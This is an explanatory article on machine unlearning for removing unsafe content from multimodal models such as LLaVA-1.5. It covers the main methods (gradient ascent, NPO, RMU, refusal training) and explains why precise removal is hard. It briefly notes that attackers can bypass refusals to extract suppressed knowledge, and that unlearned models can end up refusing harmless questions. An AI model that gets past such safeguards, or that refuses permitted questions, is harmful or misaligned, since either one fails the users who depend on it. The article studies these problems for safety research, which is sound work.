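# Machine unlearning for removing unsafe content from multimodal models, and why it is hard to do precisely

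## What does unlearning unsafe content mean in a multimodal model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen data, knowledge or behaviour, while the rest of the model stays as it was. It avoids retraining the model from scratch, which is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers first wanted it for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data from its models as well as its databases. They later adopted it as a safety measure, to stop models from producing content such as instructions for weapons or poisons.

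Multimodal models take more than one kind of input. The main type is the vision-language model, which joins a language model to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. Making such a model stop giving unsafe answers to a fixed set of test requests is fairly easy, but doing so without affecting its other answers is much harder. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this precision a persistent challenge.

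Two users might upload the same photo of a cupboard under a kitchen sink, containing bleach, a glass cleaner with ammonia and a few other bottles. One asks how to make a poisonous gas from the products, and the other asks which of them must never be mixed. A safe model should refuse the first request and answer the second, although both answers rely on the same chemistry.

### One picture and one question

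Most experiments on unlearning unsafe content use LLaVA-1.5, a small open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It has three parts. The image encoder, CLIP, turns a picture into lists of numbers. A connecting module, a small two-layer network, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, writes the answer.

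Suppose the first user uploads the cupboard photo. CLIP takes it at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 squares. For each of the 576 squares it outputs a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The connecting module then converts each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, had released half a year earlier, this step was a single matrix multiplication:

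$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the picture, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the encoder's output, $W$ the trained matrix and $H_v$ the vectors that go to the language model. LLaVA-1.5 replaces $W$ with its two layers.

The question takes a shorter route. The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one and lines these up with the 576 picture vectors. From there on it handles both kinds alike. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $A$ to a question $X_q$ is therefore a product over its tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$:

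$$p(A \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid X_v, X_q, a_{<i})$$

Many unlearning methods work by pushing this number down for unsafe answers.

In LLaVA, neither the encoder nor the connecting module takes any input from the question. Both users' photos therefore reach the language model as the same 576 vectors, and the request for poison differs from the request for a warning only in a dozen or so tokens of text. The knowledge of chemistry is probably in the language model too, because that model, Vicuna, had already learned from text before Liu and colleagues attached an encoder to it. They trained the connecting module on 595,000 captioned pictures, then trained the module and the language model together, and left the encoder's weights unchanged throughout.

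Newer models still use LLaVA-1.5's basic layout. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules with two changes. The connecting module merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one, and several layers of the encoder feed picture information into several layers of the language model. Other designs differ more. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA-1.5 with InstructBLIP, where a small extra network condenses the picture first, and with IDEFICS, where added attention layers let the language model draw on the picture as it processes text. Results from LLaVA-1.5 may not hold for those two models.

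### From deleted accounts to dangerous knowledge

Cao and Yang introduced the idea for much simpler systems in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They observed that data spreads through a system, so a recommendation engine goes on using a search record after the user has deleted it. One member of their laboratory kept getting news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!" after deleting a search that a friend had made on the member's laptop. Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget the data and everything derived from it, and proposed to judge them by how completely and how quickly they did so.

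The obvious way to make a model unlearn data is to delete the data and retrain the model. For one malware detector, retraining took over a day. Cao and Yang reduced the time to less than a second by rewriting the learning algorithm so that it depended only on a few sums over the training data. To remove an example, the system subtracts that example's contribution from each sum.

Neural networks do not reduce to a few sums. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gave the strict definition that the field still uses, which requires that training on a data point and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The paper's method splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and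 combines their predictions by vote, so deleting a data point requires retraining only one small model. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple shopping dataset. On the image collection ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times faster and lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, though starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about 2 points.

Exact methods like this one guarantee the same result as retraining. Approximate methods change the weights of the existing model and aim to land close to it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the two standards as

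$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ a model retrained without the data, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution over training runs and $\tau$ the tolerated distance. For large language models even the second standard is mostly theoretical. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that complete retraining is generally infeasible at that scale, so there is no retrained model to compare with.

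Unlearning for safety had a different origin. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with an unlearning method meant to lower a model's score on them. They reasoned that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a successful attacker would get nothing if the model no longer had the knowledge. The benchmark is still in use, and in November 2026 *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested methods on it with two small text-only models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

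Li and colleagues also recognised that much scientific knowledge serves defence as well as attack, so removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving the public the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved professionals. That may work for virologists, but a parent with a question about bleach would have only the unlearned model.

### Three aims under one name

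Researchers use "unlearning" for tasks as different as deleting a person's photos, removing knowledge of pathogens, and getting a model to decline a question.

Removing the influence of data is the oldest aim and the only one with a clear definition, but it suits safety poorly because the remaining data can imply what was deleted. If a developer deletes every training document that explains how to make toxic gas from household products and retrains, the new model could still infer the unsafe answer from warning labels and first-aid pages that contain the same fact. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about Spiderman in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A developer can retrain an image generator without the copyrighted pictures of him found in the data, and the model may still produce a lookalike from what is left, such as photos of people in Halloween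 costumes.

Li and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge, so that the model could no longer supply the dangerous facts, wherever it got them. In the cupboard photo example, this would protect against the first user but fail the second, because a model that doesn't know the chemistry can't warn anyone.

Suppressing behaviour is a less demanding aim, because the model keeps the chemistry and only stops giving it out in answer to certain requests. Of the three aims, only this one could serve both users. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, think it may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but that data protection law may require real removal. However, the suppressed knowledge is still in the model for an attacker to extract, a weakness Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most methods that adjust a model's weights using gradients as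 suppression, whatever their inventors intended.

Papers often shift from one aim to another. Balaji and colleagues define unlearning as removing the influence of a set of data, but then train their models to give a fixed refusal, which is suppression. Yoon and colleagues object to this practice. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of data and call the rest alignment, editing or suppression. In their view, even the WMDP benchmark measures a suppressed capability, because it tests for lower scores without comparing the result with a retrained model. Their objection is reasonable, because readers will assume that "unlearned" knowledge is gone. But the broader usage is now established, so the practical remedy is to check what each experiment measured.

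### A name or a whole passage

Most earlier work on unlearning in vision-language models dealt with privacy, where the model has to forget a person. In *SAFEERASER*, which introduces a benchmark for unlearning unsafe content, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that this is easier to specify, because a word or short phrase can identify a person, while harmful knowledge usually takes a sentence or a passage to express. You et al. add that examples in a privacy dataset cluster around particular names, while the harmful content in a safety dataset covers many subjects in many different wordings, which blurs the line between harmful and ordinary language.

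The difference is one of degree, because forgetting a person is also hard to define. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting Stephen King would mean forgetting the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or the films that others made from them. But a developer can at least start with a list of names, and no such list exists for the cupboard photo. "Bleach", "ammonia" and "mix" belong in the safe answer as much as in the unsafe one, and the harm lies in what the reader is told to do.

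### Forget sets, retain sets and scores

A developer specifies the unsafe content through examples. The forget set contains examples of what the model should stop producing. For a vision-language model, each one consists of a picture, a question and an unsafe answer. The retain set contains harmless examples, which the developer uses in the same training to preserve the model's other abilities. You et al., for instance, paired 6,128 unsafe examples with as many harmless ones from ScienceQA, a collection of science questions.

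In the privacy setting, the forget set is part of the original training data, but the term has changed meaning in work on unsafe content. Chen and colleagues built their forget set by collecting pictures, writing harmful questions about them and having LLaVA-1.5-7B generate the unsafe answers. Nobody knows which training documents led to those answers, so the model can't be retrained without those documents, and the strict definition cannot apply.

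Researchers mostly carry out the training with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ untouched and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds on top:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix holds about 26 million numbers. If $A$ and $B$ are each 8 numbers wide on their shorter side, together they hold about 82,000. Chen et al. and You et al. both trained this way.

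Two scores describe how the model responds to unsafe requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these requests that get an unsafe answer, and the refusal rate is the share that the model declines to answer. Chen et al. measured both on LLaVA-1.5-7B before any unlearning and found an ASR of 64.1% and a refusal rate of 10.3%. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a harmless or meaningless answer to an unsafe request. You et al. used GPT-4o to decide what counts as unsafe, while Balaji et al. combined two automatic checks with three human annotators.

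### Precision and its two errors

Precision is how far unlearning removes the unsafe content and nothing else. It can fail in two directions. Under-removal leaves unsafe content that the model can still produce: the first user rewords the question and gets the recipe. Over-removal destroys harmless abilities: the second user asks what not to mix and gets a refusal, or nonsense. (In statistics "precision" counts only false alarms. Here it covers both errors.)

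ASR detects only under-removal, and only for the requests in the test. It counts unsafe answers, so a model that never answers anything scores a perfect 0%. Adding the refusal rate helps less than expected, as three hypothetical models show.

| Model after unlearning | ASR | Refusal rate on unsafe requests | Tells the second user what not to mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only unsafe requests | 0% | 100% | Yes |
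| Refuses every request | 0% | 100% | No |
| Produces nonsense | 0% | 0% | No |

Chen and colleagues produced a real example of the third model when they unlearned LLaVA-1.5-7B with gradient ascent, which makes the unsafe answers less likely but uses no retain set to limit the effect on other answers. ASR fell from 64.1% to 0%. The refusal rate also fell to 0%, because the model had stopped producing refusals along with everything else. On harmless questions, its answers scored 0 for overlap with the original model's answers, and GPT-4o rated them 0 out of 100 for correctness, helpfulness and relevance.

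Cooper and colleagues doubt that such a result should be called unlearning, since it targets nothing. The models in the first two rows of the table are harder to tell apart, because both do exactly what a developer wants on every unsafe request. Only harmless questions can distinguish them, and not all of them will. A model might pass a test on school science and still refuse to discuss a cupboard full of cleaning products.

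## How do the main unlearning methods change a model?

All the main methods are forms of fine-tuning. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, and a training program lowers it by changing the weights in small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. What distinguishes the methods is mainly the loss. Most of them build on the standard loss for training language models:

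$$L(D,\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(X,A)\in D}\log p_\theta(A\mid X)$$

$D$ is a set of $|D|$ examples, $X$ is the picture and question together, $A$ is the answer, and $p_\theta(A\mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to give the listed answers, and it grows as they become less likely. Below, $D_F$ is the forget set, $D_R$ is the retain set, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original model's weights.

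In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) set out the four simplest methods for text-only models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on biographies of 200 authors invented by GPT-4, then tried to make the models forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because these authors appear nowhere else, the researchers could also train a comparison model that had never seen the forgotten ones. Chen, Deng and colleagues later applied the same four methods to pictures and text in *SafeEraser*. Most of these methods are still standard baselines, for example in *Replay What Matters* (2026).

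### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It uses only the forget set and changes the weights so that the loss on it rises, which is the same as minimising

$$L_{GA} = -L(D_F,\theta)$$

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the answers to be removed, to try to undo what the model learned. Unlike ordinary training, it pushes harder as it progresses. To choose a token, the model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to its score is $1-p$. Ordinary training raises the score in proportion to this gradient, so the push weakens as the model learns and is only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion, so the push strengthens as the token becomes less likely. It is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and stays close to 1 as $p$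 falls further.

The loss has no minimum either. Halving an answer's probability always lowers its logarithm by 0.69, whether it falls from a half to a quarter or from one in a million to one in two million, so training never reaches an endpoint.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget 1% of the TOFU authors. The model came closest to the retrained comparison model at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically, which they call catastrophic collapse. A developer could stop training early, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop. The best stopping point is even harder to find for unsafe content, because there is no retrained model to compare with.

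After gradient ascent, the model tends to produce nonsense, even in answer to harmless questions. An unsafe answer about cleaning products consists largely of words such as "the", "then" and "pour", and the loss makes all of them less likely. You et al. describe this as penalising generic language patterns along with the harmful content. Harmless answers are affected because the model uses the same weights to write those words elsewhere.

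### Adding a retain loss

The obvious remedy is to train on harmless examples at the same time. Gradient difference does this by adding the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L_{GD} = -L(D_F,\theta) + L(D_R,\theta)$$

The second term is a retain loss, which is any term that penalises damage to harmless behaviour. Maini and colleagues drew one random retain example for every forget example. If ascent makes "then" less likely everywhere, harmless answers that contain it also become less likely. This raises the retain loss, and later steps repair some of the damage.

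KL minimisation keeps the first term and uses a different retain loss:

$$L_{KL} = -L(D_F,\theta) + \mathrm{KL}_R, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_R = \mathbb{E}_{s,i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a retain example, $s_{<i}$ is the part before token $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_{s,i}$ means the average over the tokens of each example and then over the examples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

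$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. Suppose that after "never mix bleach with", the original model gives "ammonia" a probability of 80% and "acids" 20%, and that unlearning changes these to 40% and 60%. The divergence is then $0.8\log 2 + 0.2\log\tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.33. It would be 0 if both models gave the same probabilities.

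Gradient difference checks only the probability of the next word in the retain example, whereas KL minimisation compares the probabilities of all possible next words, which requires running the original model alongside the new one. In SafeEraser, both methods train the new model to imitate the original, because Chen, Deng and colleagues had the original model write the retain answers. Gradient difference uses those answers, while KL minimisation uses the original model's probabilities for each word.

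Neither method puts a lower bound on the total loss. The retain loss cannot fall below zero, but the ascent term can decrease without limit, so the total can keep falling while harmless answers get worse. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even with a retain loss. One Llama-2-7B model, asked about an invented author's plans, started a normal sentence and ended it with "running running running".

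On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the retain loss confined most of the damage to unsafe requests. Chen, Deng and colleagues found that both methods made the model give meaningless answers to those requests, with a refusal rate of 0%. GPT-4o still rated its answers to retain-set questions 85 out of 100 after gradient difference and 79 after KL minimisation. This is a big improvement on gradient ascent alone, but only for questions like those in the retain set.

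### Preference optimisation towards refusals

Preference optimisation (PO) drops the ascent term. The developer copies the forget set, replaces each unsafe answer with a refusal, and trains on the result together with the retain set:

$$L_{PO} = L(D_{\text{refusal}},\theta) + L(D_R,\theta)$$

$D_{\text{refusal}}$ is the rewritten forget set. Maini and colleagues filled it with 100 variations on "I do not know the answer". Chen, Deng and colleagues drew from a list of apologies that mention harmful information.

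Both terms are ordinary training losses with a minimum of zero, so the gradient for each token shrinks as the refusal becomes likely. The formula doesn't include the unsafe answer, which becomes less likely only because probabilities add up to 1. If the model is almost certain to begin with "I'm sorry", little probability remains for "First, pour".

The name "preference optimisation" (PO) is misleading because this loss doesn't compare preferences. The name comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Maini and colleagues tried DPO, found it unstable and settled on the simpler loss. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for making models forget people in text and images, uses a DPO-style loss and also calls it preference optimisation. Two papers that report results for "PO" may therefore have tested different methods. The simpler version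 is hard to distinguish from safety fine-tuning, which also trains on unsafe requests paired with refusals.

Of the four methods in SafeEraser, only preference optimization (PO) made the model refuse to any real extent, and it did so for nearly every unsafe request. It also did the least harm to other abilities, which Chen, Deng and colleagues think may be because it doesn't use gradient ascent. Its typical fault is that the model refuses too often. Zhang and colleagues found that text-only models answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions after this kind of training.

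Developers can also combine these terms. Balaji and colleagues trained their three vision-language models with

$$L = -0.5\,L(D_F,\theta) + 1.0\,L(D_{\text{refusal}},\theta) + 1.0\,\mathrm{KL}_R$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is the KL retain loss on normal data. The first term makes the unsafe answer less likely, and the second supplies a refusal to take its place.

### Negative preference optimisation

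Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to keep the downward push of gradient ascent but weaken it as the unwanted answer becomes rarer. They started from DPO. Let $r$ be an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original model:

$$r = \frac{p_\theta(A\mid X)}{p_{\theta_0}(A\mid X)}$$

For a better answer with ratio $r_w$ and a worse one with ratio $r_l$, the DPO loss is

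$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r_w - \beta\log r_l\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A forget set contains only worse answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the $r_w$ term and doubled the constant in front, which gives

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{D_F}$ means the average over the forget set, and $\beta$ is a positive setting called the inverse temperature. Since $r^\beta$ is never negative, the loss cannot fall below zero.

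The gradient of this loss is the same as that of gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta+1}$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $w = 1$ and the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, when the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the weight is $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18.

| Probability of the unwanted answer, relative to the start | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.6 |
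|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent, so the choice of $\beta$ matters. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used 0.9, and Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) used 0.6 on LLaVA-1.5 in *Safety Mirage*.

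Answer length also matters, because $r$ is calculated for the whole answer. If every token in a 100-token answer becomes 2.3% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls to about a tenth of its original value. NPO therefore slows down sooner on a long recipe than on a name.

NPO never completely stops changing the model, because the weight on each forget example approaches zero without reaching it. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would therefore multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly double it under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples have little in common, which is unlikely for a set of unsafe requests. Their experiments are more convincing.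 On TOFU, gradient ascent peaked and then collapsed, whereas NPO levelled off and remained stable.

After NPO with a retain loss, the Llama-2 model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences of the usual form, but with the wrong facts. This is a good result for invented authors, because the comparison model's answers are also guesses. It could be dangerous when someone asks which cleaning products in a cupboard must never be mixed, because a refusal would be safer than a fluent wrong answer.

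### Representation misdirection

The methods so far all change the probabilities of answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP benchmark, works inside the model instead. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for it. RMU distorts these vectors when the model processes dangerous text:

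$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2\Big]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The target is $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction and $c$ sets the target's length. Li and colleagues drew $\mathbf{u}$ before training and kept it fixed.

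Training thus moves every token of every dangerous text towards the same vector. If they all reached it, the later layers would receive the same input for "bleach" as for "ammonia". Li and colleagues also made the target vector much longer than ordinary ones, because their experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing long vectors. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a lower limit of zero, because it is a squared distance.

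The retain loss keeps the vectors for harmless text where they were:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_R}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t)-M_{\theta_0}(t)\big\|^2\Big], \qquad L_{RMU} = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. They also needed no unsafe questions or answers, because the method works with any text on the subject. Their forget sets were biology papers and GitHub documents about hacking.

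A fixed $c$ may suit one layer or text better than another, because the original vectors differ in length. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, a variant that sets the target's length to a multiple of the original vector's length.

Chen, Yao and colleagues applied NPO and RMU to LLaVA-1.5-7B and sorted its answers to unsafe requests from VLGuard, a dataset of safe and unsafe questions about pictures.

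| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe answer | Irrelevant answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 30.1% | 5.7% |
| After NPO | 2.5% | 46.4% | 51.1% |
| After RMU | 1.3% | 94.0% | 4.8% |

After RMU, the model gave irrelevant answers 94% of the time, which fits a method that scrambles what the later layers receive. But another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, classified the answers, and it was told to label an answer irrelevant if it was vague, badly written or contained nonsense. The 94% may therefore include gibberish as well as sensible answers to some other question.

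The refusals after NPO are more surprising, because its forget loss contains no refusals. The original model already refused occasionally, so refusals may have been the next most likely answer once NPO had suppressed the unsafe ones. Chen, Yao and colleagues also gave NPO only the unsafe requests, whereas the usual method includes the answers.

### An ordinary training term for vision-language models

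When Chen, Yao and colleagues moved these methods from text-only models to LLaVA-1.5, training was often unstable, and some models collapsed. A retain loss of the kind that belongs to each method was not enough, so they added the ordinary fine-tuning loss that had trained LLaVA in the first place:

$$L = \ell_u + \gamma\,\big(\ell_{ft} + \alpha\,\ell_{mu}\big)$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the forget loss of NPO or RMU, and $\ell_{mu}$ is the matching retain loss. For RMU, the retain loss is the squared distance given above. For NPO, it mirrors the forget loss and makes harmless examples more likely than before. The new term $\ell_{ft}$ is the standard loss $L(D_R,\theta)$, computed on a mixture of LLaVA's own fine-tuning data and harmless questions from VLGuard. They set $\alpha$ to 1 for both methods, and $\gamma$ to 1.0 for NPO and 1.2 for RMU.

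The paper's only explanation for the extra term is that it stabilises training. For RMU, a plausible reason is that the retain loss compares vectors at one early layer and treats all deviations of the same size alike. Some of these deviations don't affect the answer, while others grow through the remaining layers and change it completely. The fine-tuning loss depends directly on the answer, so it penalises the deviations that change it. In LLaVA the answer also depends on 576 picture vectors, so small deviations can occur in many more places than in a short text prompt.

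### How the weights set the balance

Apart from pure gradient ascent, all these methods combine something that removes with something that preserves, and the developer decides how much each counts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes gradient difference with a single mixing weight $c$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the $c$ in RMU):

$$L = -(1-c)\,L(D_F,\theta) + c\,L(D_R,\theta)$$

When the weight $c$ is 0, this is gradient ascent; at $c = 1$ it is ordinary training on harmless examples, and at $c = 0.5$ it is standard gradient difference. Training is likely to remove too much if $c$ is too low and too little if it is too high. The weight can also change during training. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, a variant called NGDiff kept 40% more of the model's usefulness than standard gradient difference while forgetting about as well.

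On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen, Deng and colleagues raised the forget weight from 0.5 to 1.0 and then 1.5, while lowering the weight on harmless examples from 0.75 to 0.5 and then 0.25. With gradient difference, the model's ScienceQA score fell from 48.7 to 31.4 and then to 0. They conclude that a heavier forget weight improves forgetting but harms other abilities. Their results for gradient difference show only the harm, since the ASR rose slightly, from 0.5% to 1.8%. With KL minimisation, the ASR fell from 2.8% to 0%, but the ScienceQA score also ended at 0. When the ASR is already close to zero, more ascent can lower it very little and can still do a lot of damage to other abilities.

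Increasing the weight on the retain loss can even improve forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues used NPO to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget 10% of the TOFU authors and raised the retain weight from 0 to 5. The model's usefulness kept rising, but its resemblance to the comparison model rose only until the weight reached 2, then fell. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The ASR would not measure this benefit.

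The best setting also depends on how much the model has to forget. Zhang and colleagues used a retain weight of 5 to remove half the authors and 12 to remove 90% of them. Using less forget data has much the same effect as lowering its weight. When Chen, Yao and colleagues ran RMU on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a tenth of the unsafe examples, the ASR rose from 1.3% to 7.5%, and accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of questions about pictures, rose from 77.0% to 78.3%.

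The balance between forgetting and usefulness shifts during training even when the loss weights are fixed. Maini and colleagues found that models trained with gradient difference or preference optimization (PO) first lost much of their usefulness as they forgot, then regained some of it while the forgetting partly wore off.

No choice of weights protects abilities that the retain set does not cover, and adding examples to cover them can weaken the forgetting. Li and colleagues prepared harmless texts on biology and computing to go with their forget sets, but used general encyclopedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. With similar material, the model could relearn what it was supposed to lose. In the case of the cupboard photo, the examples that best preserve a warning about bleach and ammonia may also be the most likely to bring back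 the recipe.

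## Why is unsafe content hard to separate from harmless content?

Much unsafe content overlaps with harmless content. For example, a recipe for poison gas can contain the same information as a warning not to mix bleach and ammonia. Pictures make the problem worse, because a picture and a question that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together.

### Harm that arises from a combination

Hate speech researchers found early on that a harmless caption and a harmless image can be offensive together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk. The skunk picture is harmless with other captions, such as one about how skunks smell.

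They built a dataset of 10,000 memes on this principle. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a replacement picture and a replacement caption that would each make it harmless. They found both for 40% of the test memes, so neither part of those memes was hateful alone. In another 10%, one part was already hateful, almost always the caption. A text-only model classified 62.8% of the test memes correctly, and image-only models about 52%, barely better than guessing. Averaging the scores of a text model and an image model gave 63.2%. The best model that processed both together reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. Today's models are far stronger, but the gaps between these scores show how little of the hate lay in either part alone. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, have since tested unlearning on hateful memes, where a target forgotten in text could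 return once the model was given the picture.

A picture can change what a word means. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a meme in which "blast" suggests an explosion because the picture shows a man in traditional dress. The same caption is about having fun when the picture shows friends dancing.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) applied the idea to vision-language models with SIUO, a benchmark that pairs safe pictures with safe questions that can together lead to unsafe answers. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as one of several cases, including those where the text, the picture or both are already unsafe. Safe pictures paired with safe questions are the hardest case for unlearning, because everything in the forget example except the pairing is acceptable elsewhere, but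 the forget loss penalises the whole answer.

### One question, two pictures

A question such as "How do I mix these?" is harmless when it comes with a picture of flour and eggs but dangerous when the picture shows household chemicals. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MSSBench, a benchmark of 1,960 picture-request pairs of this kind, half of them safe. In one example, a user asks how to practise running, and the picture shows either a clean path or a cliff edge. A good answer to an unsafe request points out the danger.

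The models of 2024 mostly responded to safe and unsafe cases in the same way. In the chat part of the test, LLaVA-1.6 responded correctly to 99.1% of the safe cases but only 1.7% of the unsafe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on the unsafe cases, 43.5%. When Zhou and colleagues had models reason explicitly about safety, average accuracy rose, but the models also became too cautious in safe situations. Unlearning in a model like LLaVA-1.6 would have to remove an answer and also teach the model to distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, which it hardly does.

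Chen and colleagues used the same fact in SafeEraser by pairing questions from the forget set with harmless pictures to test whether the unlearned model still refused to answer.

### When the test gives the harm away

Many safety tests for vision-language models contain little harm of this kind, because the question already describes what the picture shows. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this visual safety information leakage. In one of its examples, a picture of online gambling is paired with a question that mentions an online gambling site, so a model can refuse without using the picture.

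An automatic judge, LlamaGuard3-11B-Vision, classified each picture and question together, and then the question alone, on four benchmarks. On SafeBench, it flagged 54.8% of the pairs and 54.4% of the questions alone. The two rates also differed by less than one percentage point on the other three benchmarks. A judge that made little use of the pictures would produce the same result, which weakens this evidence.

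Their own benchmark, VLSBench, gives firmer evidence. Language models wrote harmful questions about pictures of sensitive objects or risky scenes, and GPT-4o then reworded the questions so that the text alone no longer revealed the harm. One question, paired with a picture of drugs and syringes, is about getting fast results with "this equipment". GPT-4o and the researchers removed pairs that were safe or did not match, which left 2,241. When refusals and warnings both counted as safe, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 6.6% of the pairs, GPT-4o to 21.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%. Safety fine-tuning on text alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of safe responses to 96.4% on SafeBench but only 14.0% on VLSBench.

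The questions in VLSBench are not harmful on their own. The harm may come from combining them with the pictures, but this is less clear because some pictures, such as those of illegal guns, are worrying by themselves. Hu and colleagues concluded that the combination matters most after two detectors for "not safe for work" images flagged none of the pictures. But these detectors mainly detect sexual content and would probably not flag a picture of a syringe.

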